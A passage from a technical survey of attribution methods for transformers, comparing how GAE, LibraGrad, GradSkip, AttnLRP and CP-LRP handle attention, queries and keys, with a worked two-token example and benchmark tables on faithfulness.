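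A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP. Their newer method, known as GAE, uses the attention matrix in place of its relevance:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot A^{(l,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C \leftarrow C + \bar A^{(l)}\,C$$

The update starts from $C = I$ and runs from the first layer to the last. This is equivalent to multiplying the matrices $I + \bar A^{(l)}$, so only the weighting of the heads has changed.

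They made the change partly because LRP needs its own code for every layer of the network, whereas GAE needs only the attention matrices and their gradients. This made it easier to cover models in which text attends to images or a decoder attends to an encoder. They also concluded that LRP was unnecessary because it added little on ViT-Base. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, GAE scored 54.6 and Transformer Attribution 54.2 (higher is better). When they removed the most relevant pixels first, GAE scored 17.3 and Transformer Attribution 17.0 (lower is better).

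Later results in *Playing the Network Backward* support this for faithfulness but not for localisation. Transformer Attribution and GAE scored almost the same in a pixel-removal test, at 7.60 and 7.62, but Transformer Attribution placed 61.5 per cent of its relevance on the object, compared with 53.3 per cent for GAE. GAE was five times faster, at 0.03 seconds per image.

### What the attention gradient contains

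The product $\nabla A \odot A$ is Gradient×Input for the attention weights. Since a head's output is $o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}v_i$, each entry equals

$$A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ji}} = A_{ji}\,(v_i\cdot g_j)$$

With the proportional rule, value-only propagation sends exactly this much relevance from token $j$'s output to token $i$'s value, summed over the value's components. GAE therefore weights an attention link by the content that passes through it. The derivative stops above the softmax, so it does not contain the factor that vanishes when attention saturates, and a token with 99 per cent of the attention can keep nearly all of its credit.

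This resemblance might suggest that GAE is a value-only method, but queries and keys enter through $g_j$. The output of one attention layer changes the tokens that enter the next, and those tokens supply the next layer's queries and keys as well as its values. For a token $x_j$ entering a later layer with one head, and leaving out LayerNorm, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{h_j}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{W_V\sum_k A_{kj}\,g_k}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\frac{W_Q}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ji}}\,k_i}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{\frac{W_K}{\sqrt d}\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{kj}}\,q_k}_{\text{key}}$$

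Here $h_j$ is the derivative that arrives through the residual connection, and $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned weights of the three linear layers. Every other quantity belongs to the later layer. Backpropagation adds all four terms and passes the sum to the earlier layer's $g_j$, and from there to its $\nabla A$.

In the example of the dog on a leash, the query term raises the gradient of the early link between the class token and the leash. Both methods from Chefer and colleagues can therefore highlight the leash for its role in directing attention to the dog's face.

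GAE does not propagate scores from an attention matrix into that layer's queries and keys. The LRP pass in Transformer Attribution does propagate relevance into them on its way to the lower layers, but the final map uses only the relevance of the attention matrices. Either method's map can show that attention to the leash mattered later, but not which features made the class token attend to it. No attention follows the last layer, so the gradient there contains no query or key term.

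These maps also have limits that have nothing to do with queries and keys:

- **Resolution.** A ViT-Base map has 14 × 14 scores. Interpolation makes it look smooth but cannot show which pixels within a patch mattered.
- **Negative evidence.** The methods discard negative products in each head before they average. If two heads give the same link 0.3 and −0.3, the average is 0.15 instead of zero, so a patch whose effects cancel appears to support the class.
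- **Neurons.** The maps score links between tokens, so they cannot rank neurons in the MLPs, queries or keys.

The scores also do not add up to the class score, so one cannot read them as shares of it.

### LibraGrad

One can also repair the gradient before any method uses it. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, start from a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A function has it if Gradient×Input, applied to the inputs and to all learned biases, adds up to the output:

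$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_m b_m\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}$$

Networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and residual connections are complete in this sense, but a product of two complete functions is not, because the total doubles. Mehri and colleagues prove that multiplying the gradients through the two factors by any $a$ and $b$ that add up to one restores completeness. If only one factor is complete, they give it the whole gradient and the other factor none.

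The softmax is not complete, so LibraGrad treats the attention matrix as a constant, and no gradient reaches the layer's softmax, queries or keys. LibraGrad also treats LayerNorm's standard deviation and the GELU's gate as constants. In some newer transformers, the MLP multiplies two branches together. LibraGrad halves the gradient through each branch, which is the uniform rule again.

The proof shows that cutting the path through queries and keys is sufficient for completeness, but not that queries and keys should receive no relevance. The formula already assigns a share of the score to learned biases. AttnLRP also assigns a share to the softmax's bias term, and with that share included, its total equals the score too. The theorem therefore favours value-only propagation only if one wants inputs and learned biases to explain the entire score.

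The experiments are more informative because one of them isolates the attention gradient. In it, Mehri and colleagues applied FullGrad+, which sums the Gradient×Input maps of every layer and of all biases, to a small vision transformer, EVA2-S, and removed LibraGrad's corrections one at a time. The deletion score below measures how much accuracy the model loses when the most relevant parts of the image are hidden first, and the segmentation score measures how well the map identifies the object's pixels. Higher is better for both.

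| Where the ordinary gradient remains | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (full LibraGrad) | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| LayerNorm | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Activation functions | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Products of MLP branches | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Everywhere | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The second row is the closest of these to the gradient fallback, since every layer except attention has its correction. Using the ordinary attention gradient worsens the deletion score by 6.5 points and the segmentation score by 7.2. This is good evidence against the fallback, though it comes from one model and a method that sums over layers.

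When LayerNorm was left uncorrected, cutting the query and key paths improved segmentation from 66.2 to 72.1 but lowered the deletion score from 61.2 to 49.9. Whether value-only gradients are more faithful can therefore depend on how other parts of the network are treated, and detaching the attention matrix without also correcting LayerNorm may make the explanation worse.

Across seven models, LibraGrad raised the average deletion score of Gradient×Input from 30.7 to 45.1 and that of FullGrad+ from 40.6 to 64.2. The tables contain exceptions to what Mehri and colleagues call a universal improvement. On DeiT3-H, for instance, the segmentation score of one Grad-CAM variant fell from 60.3 to 46.7. LibraGrad also improved attributions for MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, so part of its benefit clearly comes from something other than its treatment of attention.

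Mehri and colleagues also applied LibraGrad to GAE, removing the query and key terms from $\nabla A$. Over the six models that GAE could handle, the deletion score rose from 48.7 to 51.5 and the segmentation score from 56.4 to 64.0. GAE can evidently produce good maps without those terms. However, the gain may come as much from the LayerNorm correction as from removing the terms, since this comparison changed both.

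In the same benchmark's deletion test, CP-LRP averaged 39.8, AttnLRP 44.9, and Gradient×Input with LibraGrad 45.1. CP-LRP and LibraGrad both hold the attention matrix constant, so the 5.3-point gap between them must come from other layers or from the implementation. The similar gap of 5.1 points between CP-LRP and AttnLRP may therefore also come from something other than the queries and keys.

### GradSkip and Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

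The name of GradSkip suggests that it, too, cuts gradient paths, but "skip" refers to the residual connections, also called skip connections. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, leave the gradient paths through queries and keys intact. They use the resulting gradients to weight the heads and to decide how much relevance goes through attention and how much stays on the residual connection:

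$$R^{(l-1)} = \beta^{(l)}\,\tilde W^{(l)\top}R^{(l)} + \big(1-\beta^{(l)}\big)\,R^{(l)}$$

The matrix $\tilde W$ is a weighted average of the heads' attention matrices, adjusted for the size of the tokens, and its rows sum to one. A head gets more weight if it attends to tokens with large gradients or concentrates on few tokens. The share $\beta$ depends on the gradient-weighted size of the block's output compared with that of its input. Relevance moves between tokens along $\tilde W$ and never enters a query or key.

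GradSkip also rescales the gradients so that every layer has the same overall gradient size, which Buratti and colleagues say promotes FullGrad-completeness. But one factor per layer cannot correct errors that differ between heads. In the published formulas, the factor cannot even change the map, because each later step divides one quantity containing it by another that also contains it, and it cancels. Better-balanced gradients therefore cannot explain GradSkip's results.

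On ViT-Base, GradSkip's most relevant point lay on the object in 86.8 per cent of images, compared with 76.8 for Transformer Attribution, 58.2 for CP-LRP and 48.4 for AttnLRP. GradSkip also scored highest in a test that inserts and deletes pixels, with 0.45 against AttnLRP's 0.29 when average values replaced the deleted pixels. But AttnLRP's pointing score was 78 per cent in the HiLRP benchmark and 85.5 in *Playing the Network Backward*. The images and annotations differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the AttnLRP baseline was poorly configured, so the comparison provides little evidence about propagating relevance through queries and keys.

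Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, use gradients even more sparingly. Grad-CAM gives each patch an importance $d_i$ between 0 and 1, and this number changes the averaged attention matrix $A$ of every layer:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k}$$

The method multiplies these matrices across layers and passes no relevance to queries or keys. Jo and colleagues intend the product $d_id_j$ to favour links between two important tokens. However, $d_i$ appears in every term of the denominator and cancels whenever it is not zero, so only $d_j$, the importance of the token that supplies the content, affects the link.

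On ViT-B, with 800 images balanced across classes, the method scored better than Transformer Attribution at both inserting relevant pixels (0.755 to 0.703, higher is better) and deleting them (0.249 to 0.309, lower is better). It scored worse on both tests on the much smaller ViT-T. Like GradSkip, the method shows that gradients can improve an attention map without any relevance passing through the softmax.

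## A worked example and hard cases

An attention head with two tokens is small enough to work through every treatment by hand. The head below is hypothetical, and its relevances follow from the rules above.

Let the query, keys and values be single numbers, so that the scale factor $\sqrt d$ is 1, and ignore epsilon. The query is $q = 1$. It comes from a third token, such as the class token, whose own key and value we leave out. Token 1 has a key of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ and a value of 4. Token 2 has a key of 0 and a value of 0. Since $q = 1$, the logits equal the keys, and

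$$A_1 = \frac{e^{\ln 3}}{e^{\ln 3} + e^{0}} = \frac34, \qquad A_2 = \frac14, \qquad O = \tfrac34\cdot 4 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = 3$$

The relevance that arrives from above is also 3.

### Three treatments of the same head

Value-only propagation divides the relevance of 3 in proportion to the terms of the sum. Token 1's value contributes $0.75 \cdot 4 = 3$ and token 2's contributes 0, so they receive 3 and 0. The query and keys receive nothing.

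Gradient×Input gives the values the same relevance and then adds more for the query and keys. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two logits are

$$A_1(v_1 - O) = 0.75\,(4-3) = 0.75, \qquad A_2(v_2 - O) = 0.25\,(0-3) = -0.75$$

They cancel because attention gained by one token is lost by the other. Multiplying back through the query-key product gives

$$R(q) = q\,(0.75\,k_1 - 0.75\,k_2) = 0.824, \qquad R(k_1) = 0.75\,q\,k_1 = 0.824, \qquad R(k_2) = -0.75\,q\,k_2 = 0$$

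The total is $3 + 0.824 + 0.824 = 4.648$, but the output is 3. This agrees with the conservation equation of Ali and colleagues, in which the excess is twice the covariance of logits and values. Here the covariance is $0.75 \cdot 1.099 \cdot 4 - 0.824 \cdot 3 = 0.824$.

AttnLRP first halves the relevance at the product of weights and values. Token 1's value gets 1.5, its attention weight gets 1.5, and token 2 gets nothing for either. The softmax rule then gives

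$$R(s_1) = 1.099\,(1.5 - 0.75\cdot 1.5) = 0.412, \qquad R(s_2) = 0\cdot(0 - 0.25\cdot 1.5) = 0$$

The attention weights pass down 1.5 units of relevance. The logits receive 0.412 of this, and the softmax's bias term absorbs the remaining 1.088. The query-key product then splits the 0.412 equally between the query and token 1's key, so each receives 0.206.

| | Value-only | Gradient×Input | AttnLRP |
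|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0.824 | 0.206 |
| Key of token 1 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.206 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4.648 | 1.912 |

Gradient×Input gives the query and key 35 per cent of the relevance that reaches the query, keys and values. AttnLRP gives them 22 per cent, and value-only propagation gives them none. Other splits are just as easy to defend. For example, if a missing attention weight is replaced with equal attention instead of zero, the Shapley value assigns 2.5 to token 1's value and 0.5 to its attention weight.

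The order of multiplication also affects how relevance is split, as with the product $abc$ earlier. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention without a softmax could compute $QK^\top V$ in either order. AttnLRP's rule would give the values half of the relevance with $(QK^\top)V$ but only a quarter with $Q(K^\top V)$. A softmax allows only the first order, but the function itself does not make half the natural share for content.

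### Deleting a token

If we remove token 2 and recompute the softmax, token 1 gets all the attention and the output rises from 3 to 4. Token 2 was therefore lowering the output, yet all three treatments give it a relevance of zero.

You and colleagues use this kind of test, called leave-one-out, as their reference for an input's importance. It subtracts the output without the input from the output with it, so token 2 scores $3 - 4 = -1$. Removing token 1 instead leaves an output of 0, so token 1 scores 3, exactly its value-only relevance. For a head like this one, the general formula is

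$$O - O_{\text{without } i} = \frac{A_i\,(v_i - O)}{1 - A_i}$$

The numerator is the derivative with respect to the token's logit, which was −0.75 for token 2. The gradient therefore contained the information that token 2 was lowering the output. Gradient×Input and AttnLRP lose this information when they multiply by a key that is zero.

Value-only propagation gives token 2 zero relevance regardless of its key. Token 2 supplied no content, so a map of content should leave it blank. It did, however, take a quarter of the attention away from a token with a value of 4.

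Some attention sinks in vision transformers behave like this. An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of the attention from many other tokens. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, background patches can draw very high attention while their values stay near zero. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found many such sinks in DINOv2-G, a large pretrained vision transformer. These sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers, and their values were less than a fifth of the usual size. Setting these values to zero barely changed the final patch representations, but removing the attention to the sinks disrupted those representations. Fesser and colleagues also found sinks with values of normal size, which send much the same update to many tokens. Value-only propagation can give these sinks relevance because they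 supply content.

Changing the keys to 0 and $\ln 9$ turns token 2 into a strong sink with 90 per cent of the attention, and the output is 0.4. Removing token 2 would raise the output to 4, but value-only propagation still gives the token zero relevance. Gradient×Input now gives its key −0.791 and AttnLRP gives it −0.198, so both correctly show that the sink lowered the output. Gradient×Input also gives the query −0.791, which brings its total to −1.18 although the output is positive.

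This is an advantage of sending relevance through queries and keys, but whether it appears depends on the value of the sink's key, and that value is partly arbitrary.

### Shifting the keys

Return to the original head and add 1 to both keys. Both logits rise by 1, and the softmax ignores a change that is the same for every logit, so the attention weights and the output stay exactly as they were. Value-only relevance stays the same too. The relevance of the keys does not:

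| Added to both keys | Token 1's key, AttnLRP | Token 2's key, AttnLRP | Token 1's key, Gradient×Input | Token 2's key, Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln 3$ | 0 | 0.206 | 0 | 0.824 |
| 0 | 0.206 | 0 | 0.824 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.393 | −0.1875 | 1.574 | −0.75 |

Each row describes the same attention pattern. The relevances of the two keys always add up to the same total, because the derivatives for the logits cancel, but a suitable shift can produce any split of that total. Even the sign of token 2's relevance is undetermined. Its key lowered the output compared with a head that has no token 2, because it attracted some attention. But its low key raised the output compared with a head in which both tokens get equal attention, because it left more attention for token 1. Which of these effects the heatmap shows depends on the zero point of the keys.

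The query's relevance stays at 0.824 or 0.206 throughout, so it is safer to interpret than the relevance of a single key.

The learned bias of the key layer makes this shift. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, confirmed on language models that the key bias has no effect. They replaced every key bias in RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy on three text classification tasks stayed the same to the four decimal places they report. Doing the same to the query biases cut its accuracy on film reviews from 96 to 70 per cent.

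A shift from this bias changes the relevance of the key neurons but not that of the tokens. If the tokens themselves supply the extra 1, their relevance changes too. Suppose a photograph has the same colour cast everywhere. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the cast adds the same vector to every patch token and therefore the same amount to every key in the first layer. It cannot change attention through the keys, yet it makes the patches gain or lose relevance.

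Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had described the same weakness in older networks in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to every input image and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so that the modified digit classifier made the same predictions as the original. The plain gradient was the same for both, but Gradient×Input and LRP gave different heatmaps. They could make a chequered pattern appear in the heatmap by using it as the constant. They had to adjust the biases to cancel the shift, whereas a softmax cancels it automatically.

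Value-only propagation also has an arbitrary zero point. If we add 1 to both values and subtract 1 from the head's output in the next layer, the model computes the same function, but the values receive relevance of 3.75 and 0.25 instead of 3 and 0, and the next layer's bias receives −1. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) notes that value biases are redundant in multi-head attention. Here too, the tokens keep their relevance if the shift comes from the value layer's bias. The shifted keys are therefore an argument against reading too much into individual neurons under either treatment, and only partly against query-key propagation.

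The positive-only softmax rule for vision transformers does worse. In the original head, it gives the same relevances as the ordinary AttnLRP rule. After the shift, the relevance of the logits rises from 0.412 to 0.630 because the rule discards the negative contribution that would have offset the increase. The query's relevance rises from 0.206 to 0.315 and passes to the token it was computed from. With this rule, a key bias that has no effect on the model can therefore change the final heatmap.

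Large logits of similar size make the problem worse. If both keys are 0, each token gets half the attention, the output is 2, and neither key receives any relevance. If both keys are 5, attention is still equal, but Gradient×Input gives the keys 5 and −5, and AttnLRP gives them 1.25 and −1.25. One of two errors that You et al. suspect in softmax propagation is that LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs when the logits are all the same. That fairly describes the older rule that divides the bias term equally, but in this head AttnLRP's rule gives nothing to two zero logits and opposite relevances to two equal logits of 5.

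### Equal values

With the original keys and both values set to 3, the output is again 3, as it would be for any attention pattern. Gradient×Input and AttnLRP therefore assign zero relevance to the query and keys, and this time zero is correct. It also stays zero under any shift of the keys.

| | Value-only | Gradient×Input | AttnLRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0 |
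| Token 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Softmax's bias term | – | – | 1.5 | – |

AttnLRP's bias term absorbs half of the relevance, so this head counts for less than it would under value-only propagation. The two tokens' relevances still have a 3 to 1 ratio under every treatment, because token 1 has three times the attention. That ratio accurately reflects where the content came from, but the tokens are interchangeable, and removing either one would leave the output at 3.

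Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) start from a similar observation in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. In a simple transformer without positional encodings, repeating a single token any number of times does not change the output, because the average of identical values is that same value. A model that adds up one score per token would give a higher or lower output with each repetition. They prove that such transformers cannot represent additive models, except in trivial cases, and conclude that one score per token is not enough. Their method gives each token two scores, a value for its independent effect and an importance for its weight when it appears with others.

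In the small head, the value $v_i$ and the logit $s_i$ correspond to these two scores. They distinguish a token that supplies content from one that attracts attention, whereas a heatmap has to combine both roles into one number. Separate maps for relevance through the values and relevance through the queries and keys would preserve some of this distinction, but the second map would still depend on the zero point of the keys.

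### Saturated attention

The query and keys also lose their relevance when one token has nearly all the attention. With the original values of 4 and 0, raising token 1's key brings its attention weight close to 1. The last column shows how far the output would fall if that key were zero, which would make the attention weights equal and the output 2.

| Attention on token 1 | Output | Its value, AttnLRP | Its key, Gradient×Input | Its key, AttnLRP | Fall in output with a key of zero |
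|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.824 | 0.206 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.791 | 0.198 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 3.996 | 1.998 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 1.996 |

At a weight of 0.999, selection matters more than in any other row, since half of the output depends on the key. All three treatments still give the same map apart from its scale, which could be misread as a sign that selection hardly mattered in this head. Gradient×Input underestimates the key's effect by a factor of about 70, and AttnLRP by a factor of almost 290.

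The zero for equal values and the near-zero for saturated attention thus look the same in a heatmap, but only in the saturated case could a different attention pattern have changed the output. That change could have been large, but a very small change to the key would not have been enough to cause it.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in language models. They were using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one component's activation with its activation on another prompt. In Pythia-12B, a twelve-billion-parameter model, the gradient missed many queries and keys with a large effect, often where the replacement strongly changed the attention weights. They fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the small head with a weight of 0.999, replacing token 1's key with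 zero lowers its weight from 0.999 to 0.5. Multiplying the difference, 0.499, by the value of 4 gives 1.996, the correct answer.

This works because the output is linear in the attention weights, so the softmax causes all of the error. However, the result estimates an effect, not a share of the output. The method also requires a replacement key, while LRP needs only the original image.

### A token that matters only as a query

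The token that produces the query supplies no key or value in this head, so it affects the output only through the attention weights. With a query of 0 instead of 1, the output would be 2, and with a query of −1 it would be 1. Value-only propagation still assigns the query zero relevance in every case.

In a vision transformer, the sending token would still receive relevance through its residual connection and its own value, but earlier inputs that shaped the query would get no credit for doing so. Suppose token 1 is the dog's face from the earlier example, 0.8 of the class token's query of 1 came from the leash, and the leash has no other influence on the score. Without the leash, the query would be 0.2, the face would get 55 per cent of the attention instead of 75 per cent, and the output would fall from 3 to 2.22.

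| | Value-only | Gradient×Input | AttnLRP | Fall in output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash | 0 | 0.659 | 0.165 | 0.781 |
| Value of the dog's face | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Gradient×Input comes closest to matching both effects, at least in this head, where attention is far from saturated. But the two effects add up to 3.781, which is more than the output, because the leash affects the output only if there is a face to attend to. No method can therefore match both effects and also conserve relevance. Value-only propagation conserves relevance by assigning none to the leash. AttnLRP assigns the face only half of its effect and the leash about a fifth of its own, and leaves 1.088 not assigned to any token.

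## Effects on faithfulness

For a head with two tokens, we can work out by hand how the output changes when we remove a token. In a trained network, researchers have to test this by removing parts of the input and measuring how far the class score falls. An explanation is faithful if the parts it assigns the most relevance are also the parts whose removal lowers the score most.

By this standard, the two treatments of attention are almost equally good in standard vision transformers, where the choice of rule for the linear layers matters far more. The difference is larger in language models, but which treatment is better depends on the test.

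### Perturbation tests

The usual experiment is a perturbation test, also known as pixel flipping. It ranks the $N$ parts of an input by relevance and replaces them one after another with a neutral value such as zero. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements, the average class score along the way is

$$A = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

This is the area under the curve of the score. A faithful explanation makes it small when the most relevant parts go first and large when the least relevant parts go first. The difference combines both:

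$$\Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better. The test can also start from a blank input and add the parts back, as Ali and colleagues did. Adding the least relevant parts first produces the same inputs as removing the most relevant parts first, in reverse order, so both versions give the same areas. The masking tests in *Revisiting LRP* and the pixel-removal test in *Playing the Network Backward* are variants of this test.

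The main weakness of these tests is that they produce unnatural inputs. A photograph with thousands of blank pixels is unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence is missing. Results from Achtibat and colleagues show how large this effect can be. When they removed pixels in random order, the average score was 4.71. When they started with the pixels Grad-CAM rated most relevant, it was 5.35, so removing those pixels did less harm than removing random ones. The likely reason is that Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so following their order blanks out whole patches and leaves others intact, while random removal damages every patch at once.

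Taking the difference between the two orders cancels much of this. Grad-CAM scored 5.63 with the least relevant pixels first, so its $\Delta A$ is only 0.27. Achtibat and colleagues report the difference for this reason, following a 2024 proposal by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff. The result can still depend on the value used to replace pixels.

### Results for vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested three vision transformers on 3,200 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by setting individual pixels to zero. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The table gives $\Delta A$.

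| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| GAE (gradient-weighted rollout) | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
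| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers without using gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the original. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of the image.

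AttnLRP came first on all three models, and CP-LRP with the gamma rule came a close second. A score of 6.19 means that the class score was on average 6.19 points higher when the least relevant pixels were removed first. KernelSHAP is the strongest competitor, but it used 2,000 altered copies per image, while LRP needs a single backward pass. KernelSHAP also divided each image into about 100 regions and gave all pixels in a region the same value, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test that ranks individual pixels. The Gradient×Input score on ViT-B/16 is less certain than the others because an appendix to the paper gives 0.90 instead of 0.80, but the difference has little effect on the ranking.

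### The gamma rule and the attention rule

Anyone who compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP as Ali and colleagues published it sees 6.19 against 2.53 on ViT-B/16, and may conclude that relevance has to pass through the queries and keys. But the two methods also use different rules for the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues also ran AttnLRP with the epsilon rule throughout, which allows us to separate the two changes:

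| | Epsilon rule | Gamma rule | Gain from the gamma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 6.06 | 3.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.79 | 6.19 | 3.40 |
| Gain from queries and keys | 0.26 | 0.13 | |

The total gap is 3.66 points. Propagation through queries and keys accounts for 4 to 7 per cent of it, depending on which change comes first, and the gamma rule accounts for the rest.

With the gamma rule, AttnLRP's 0.13-point advantage over CP-LRP comes from both halves of the test. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the average score was 1.48 for AttnLRP and 1.53 for CP-LRP, where lower is better. When the least relevant were removed first, the scores were 7.67 and 7.59, where higher is better. The standard errors are about 0.02, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The overall advantage is still only 2 per cent of CP-LRP's score, and Achtibat and colleagues themselves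 describe the two sets of heatmaps as similar.

On the larger models, the attention rule added 0.20 points for ViT-L/16 and 0.07 for ViT-L/32. The standard error is 0.04 for each method, so the ViT-L/32 difference could be chance. The gamma rule added about 2 points to CP-LRP on both models. These results are the basis for the earlier advice that users who care about speed can bypass the softmax in standard vision transformers.

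Even the 0.13 points may not come from the simple softmax rule. When Achtibat and colleagues searched for the best combination of rules, the positive-only softmax rule in particular improved faithfulness over blocking relevance at the softmax. This rule also lets a meaningless key bias change the heatmap, as in the example with shifted keys.

Achtibat and colleagues used perturbation tests to search for the gamma values, then scored the methods with the same kind of test. This should not favour either LRP variant over the other, because the search arrived at the same linear-layer rules for both. It could favour both over KernelSHAP, which ran mostly with default settings. Achtibat and colleagues also warn that other models may need different gamma values.

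The gamma rule probably helps so much because the test ranks single pixels, and noise from many layers disrupts that ranking. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that the epsilon rule works well for language, while other rules work better for vision models, especially in convolutional layers.

### Larger gaps in language models

Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule with both treatments for LLaMa 2-7b, so the gamma rule cannot distort the comparison. They ranked whole tokens and replaced a token's input vector with zeros. The two tasks were classifying IMDB film reviews and predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article.

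| Task | GAE | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Wikipedia | 9.79 | 7.85 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored 45 per cent higher than CP-LRP on the reviews and 39 per cent higher on Wikipedia, where CP-LRP also lost to GAE.

The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was most striking for Mixtral 8x7b, a larger language model that answered questions about a given passage. The token rated most relevant was in the annotated answer for 96 per cent of the questions with AttnLRP and 50 per cent with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, an older design, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent.

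This test measures what Achtibat and colleagues call plausibility, and it involves no perturbation. It assumes that the model relies only on the annotated answer, which they admit is not entirely accurate. In one of their examples, AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the annotated answer, "France", while CP-LRP gave the most to "Normandy". "Normandy" counts as an error in this test, although the word may well have helped the model find the answer.

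Mixtral and LLaMa 2 also differ from a vision transformer outside attention. Their MLPs multiply two branches, one of which acts as a gate for the other. Mixtral additionally has several MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a softmax that decides how much each one counts. Ali and colleagues did not discuss these layers, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP themselves. They held the gates and the expert weights constant, by analogy with the attention weights. To find out which layers were responsible for the gap, they started with CP-LRP's rules everywhere and replaced them one kind of layer at a time:

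| AttnLRP rules in | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, accuracy | Flan-T5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated MLPs and expert weights | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Attention accounts for 47 per cent of the gap on the reviews, 53 per cent on Wikipedia and 43 per cent for Mixtral. In Flan-T5, which has neither gated MLPs nor experts, the gap is small and attention accounts for all of it. Replacing the layers in another order might change these shares. Even so, only about half of AttnLRP's large lead in the newer language models is related to queries and keys. The other half cannot carry over to a standard vision transformer, which has no gated MLPs or experts.

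Changing only how relevance passes through attention still raised the scores more in LLaMa 2 than in a vision transformer, by 21 to 22 per cent compared with 10 per cent on ViT-B/16 when both methods used the epsilon rule. At least two features of LLaMa 2 could plausibly explain the difference, though the ablation does not test either: its rotary encodings, which get no relevance from value-only propagation, and its strong attention to the token that marks the start of a text. In the Mount Everest example, CP-LRP put much of its relevance on that token and highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts", while AttnLRP highlighted the correct token most strongly.

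### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. compared the two treatments by a different standard and viewed CP-LRP more favourably. In BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, they removed one token at a time by using the attention mask to stop other tokens from attending to it. The resulting change in the score is the token's leave-one-out value. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation $r$ between these values and the relevances, then averaged the correlations across texts. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

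The texts came from SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and from IMDB, which has whole reviews. The table gives $\Delta A$ from a perturbation test that You and colleagues also ran.

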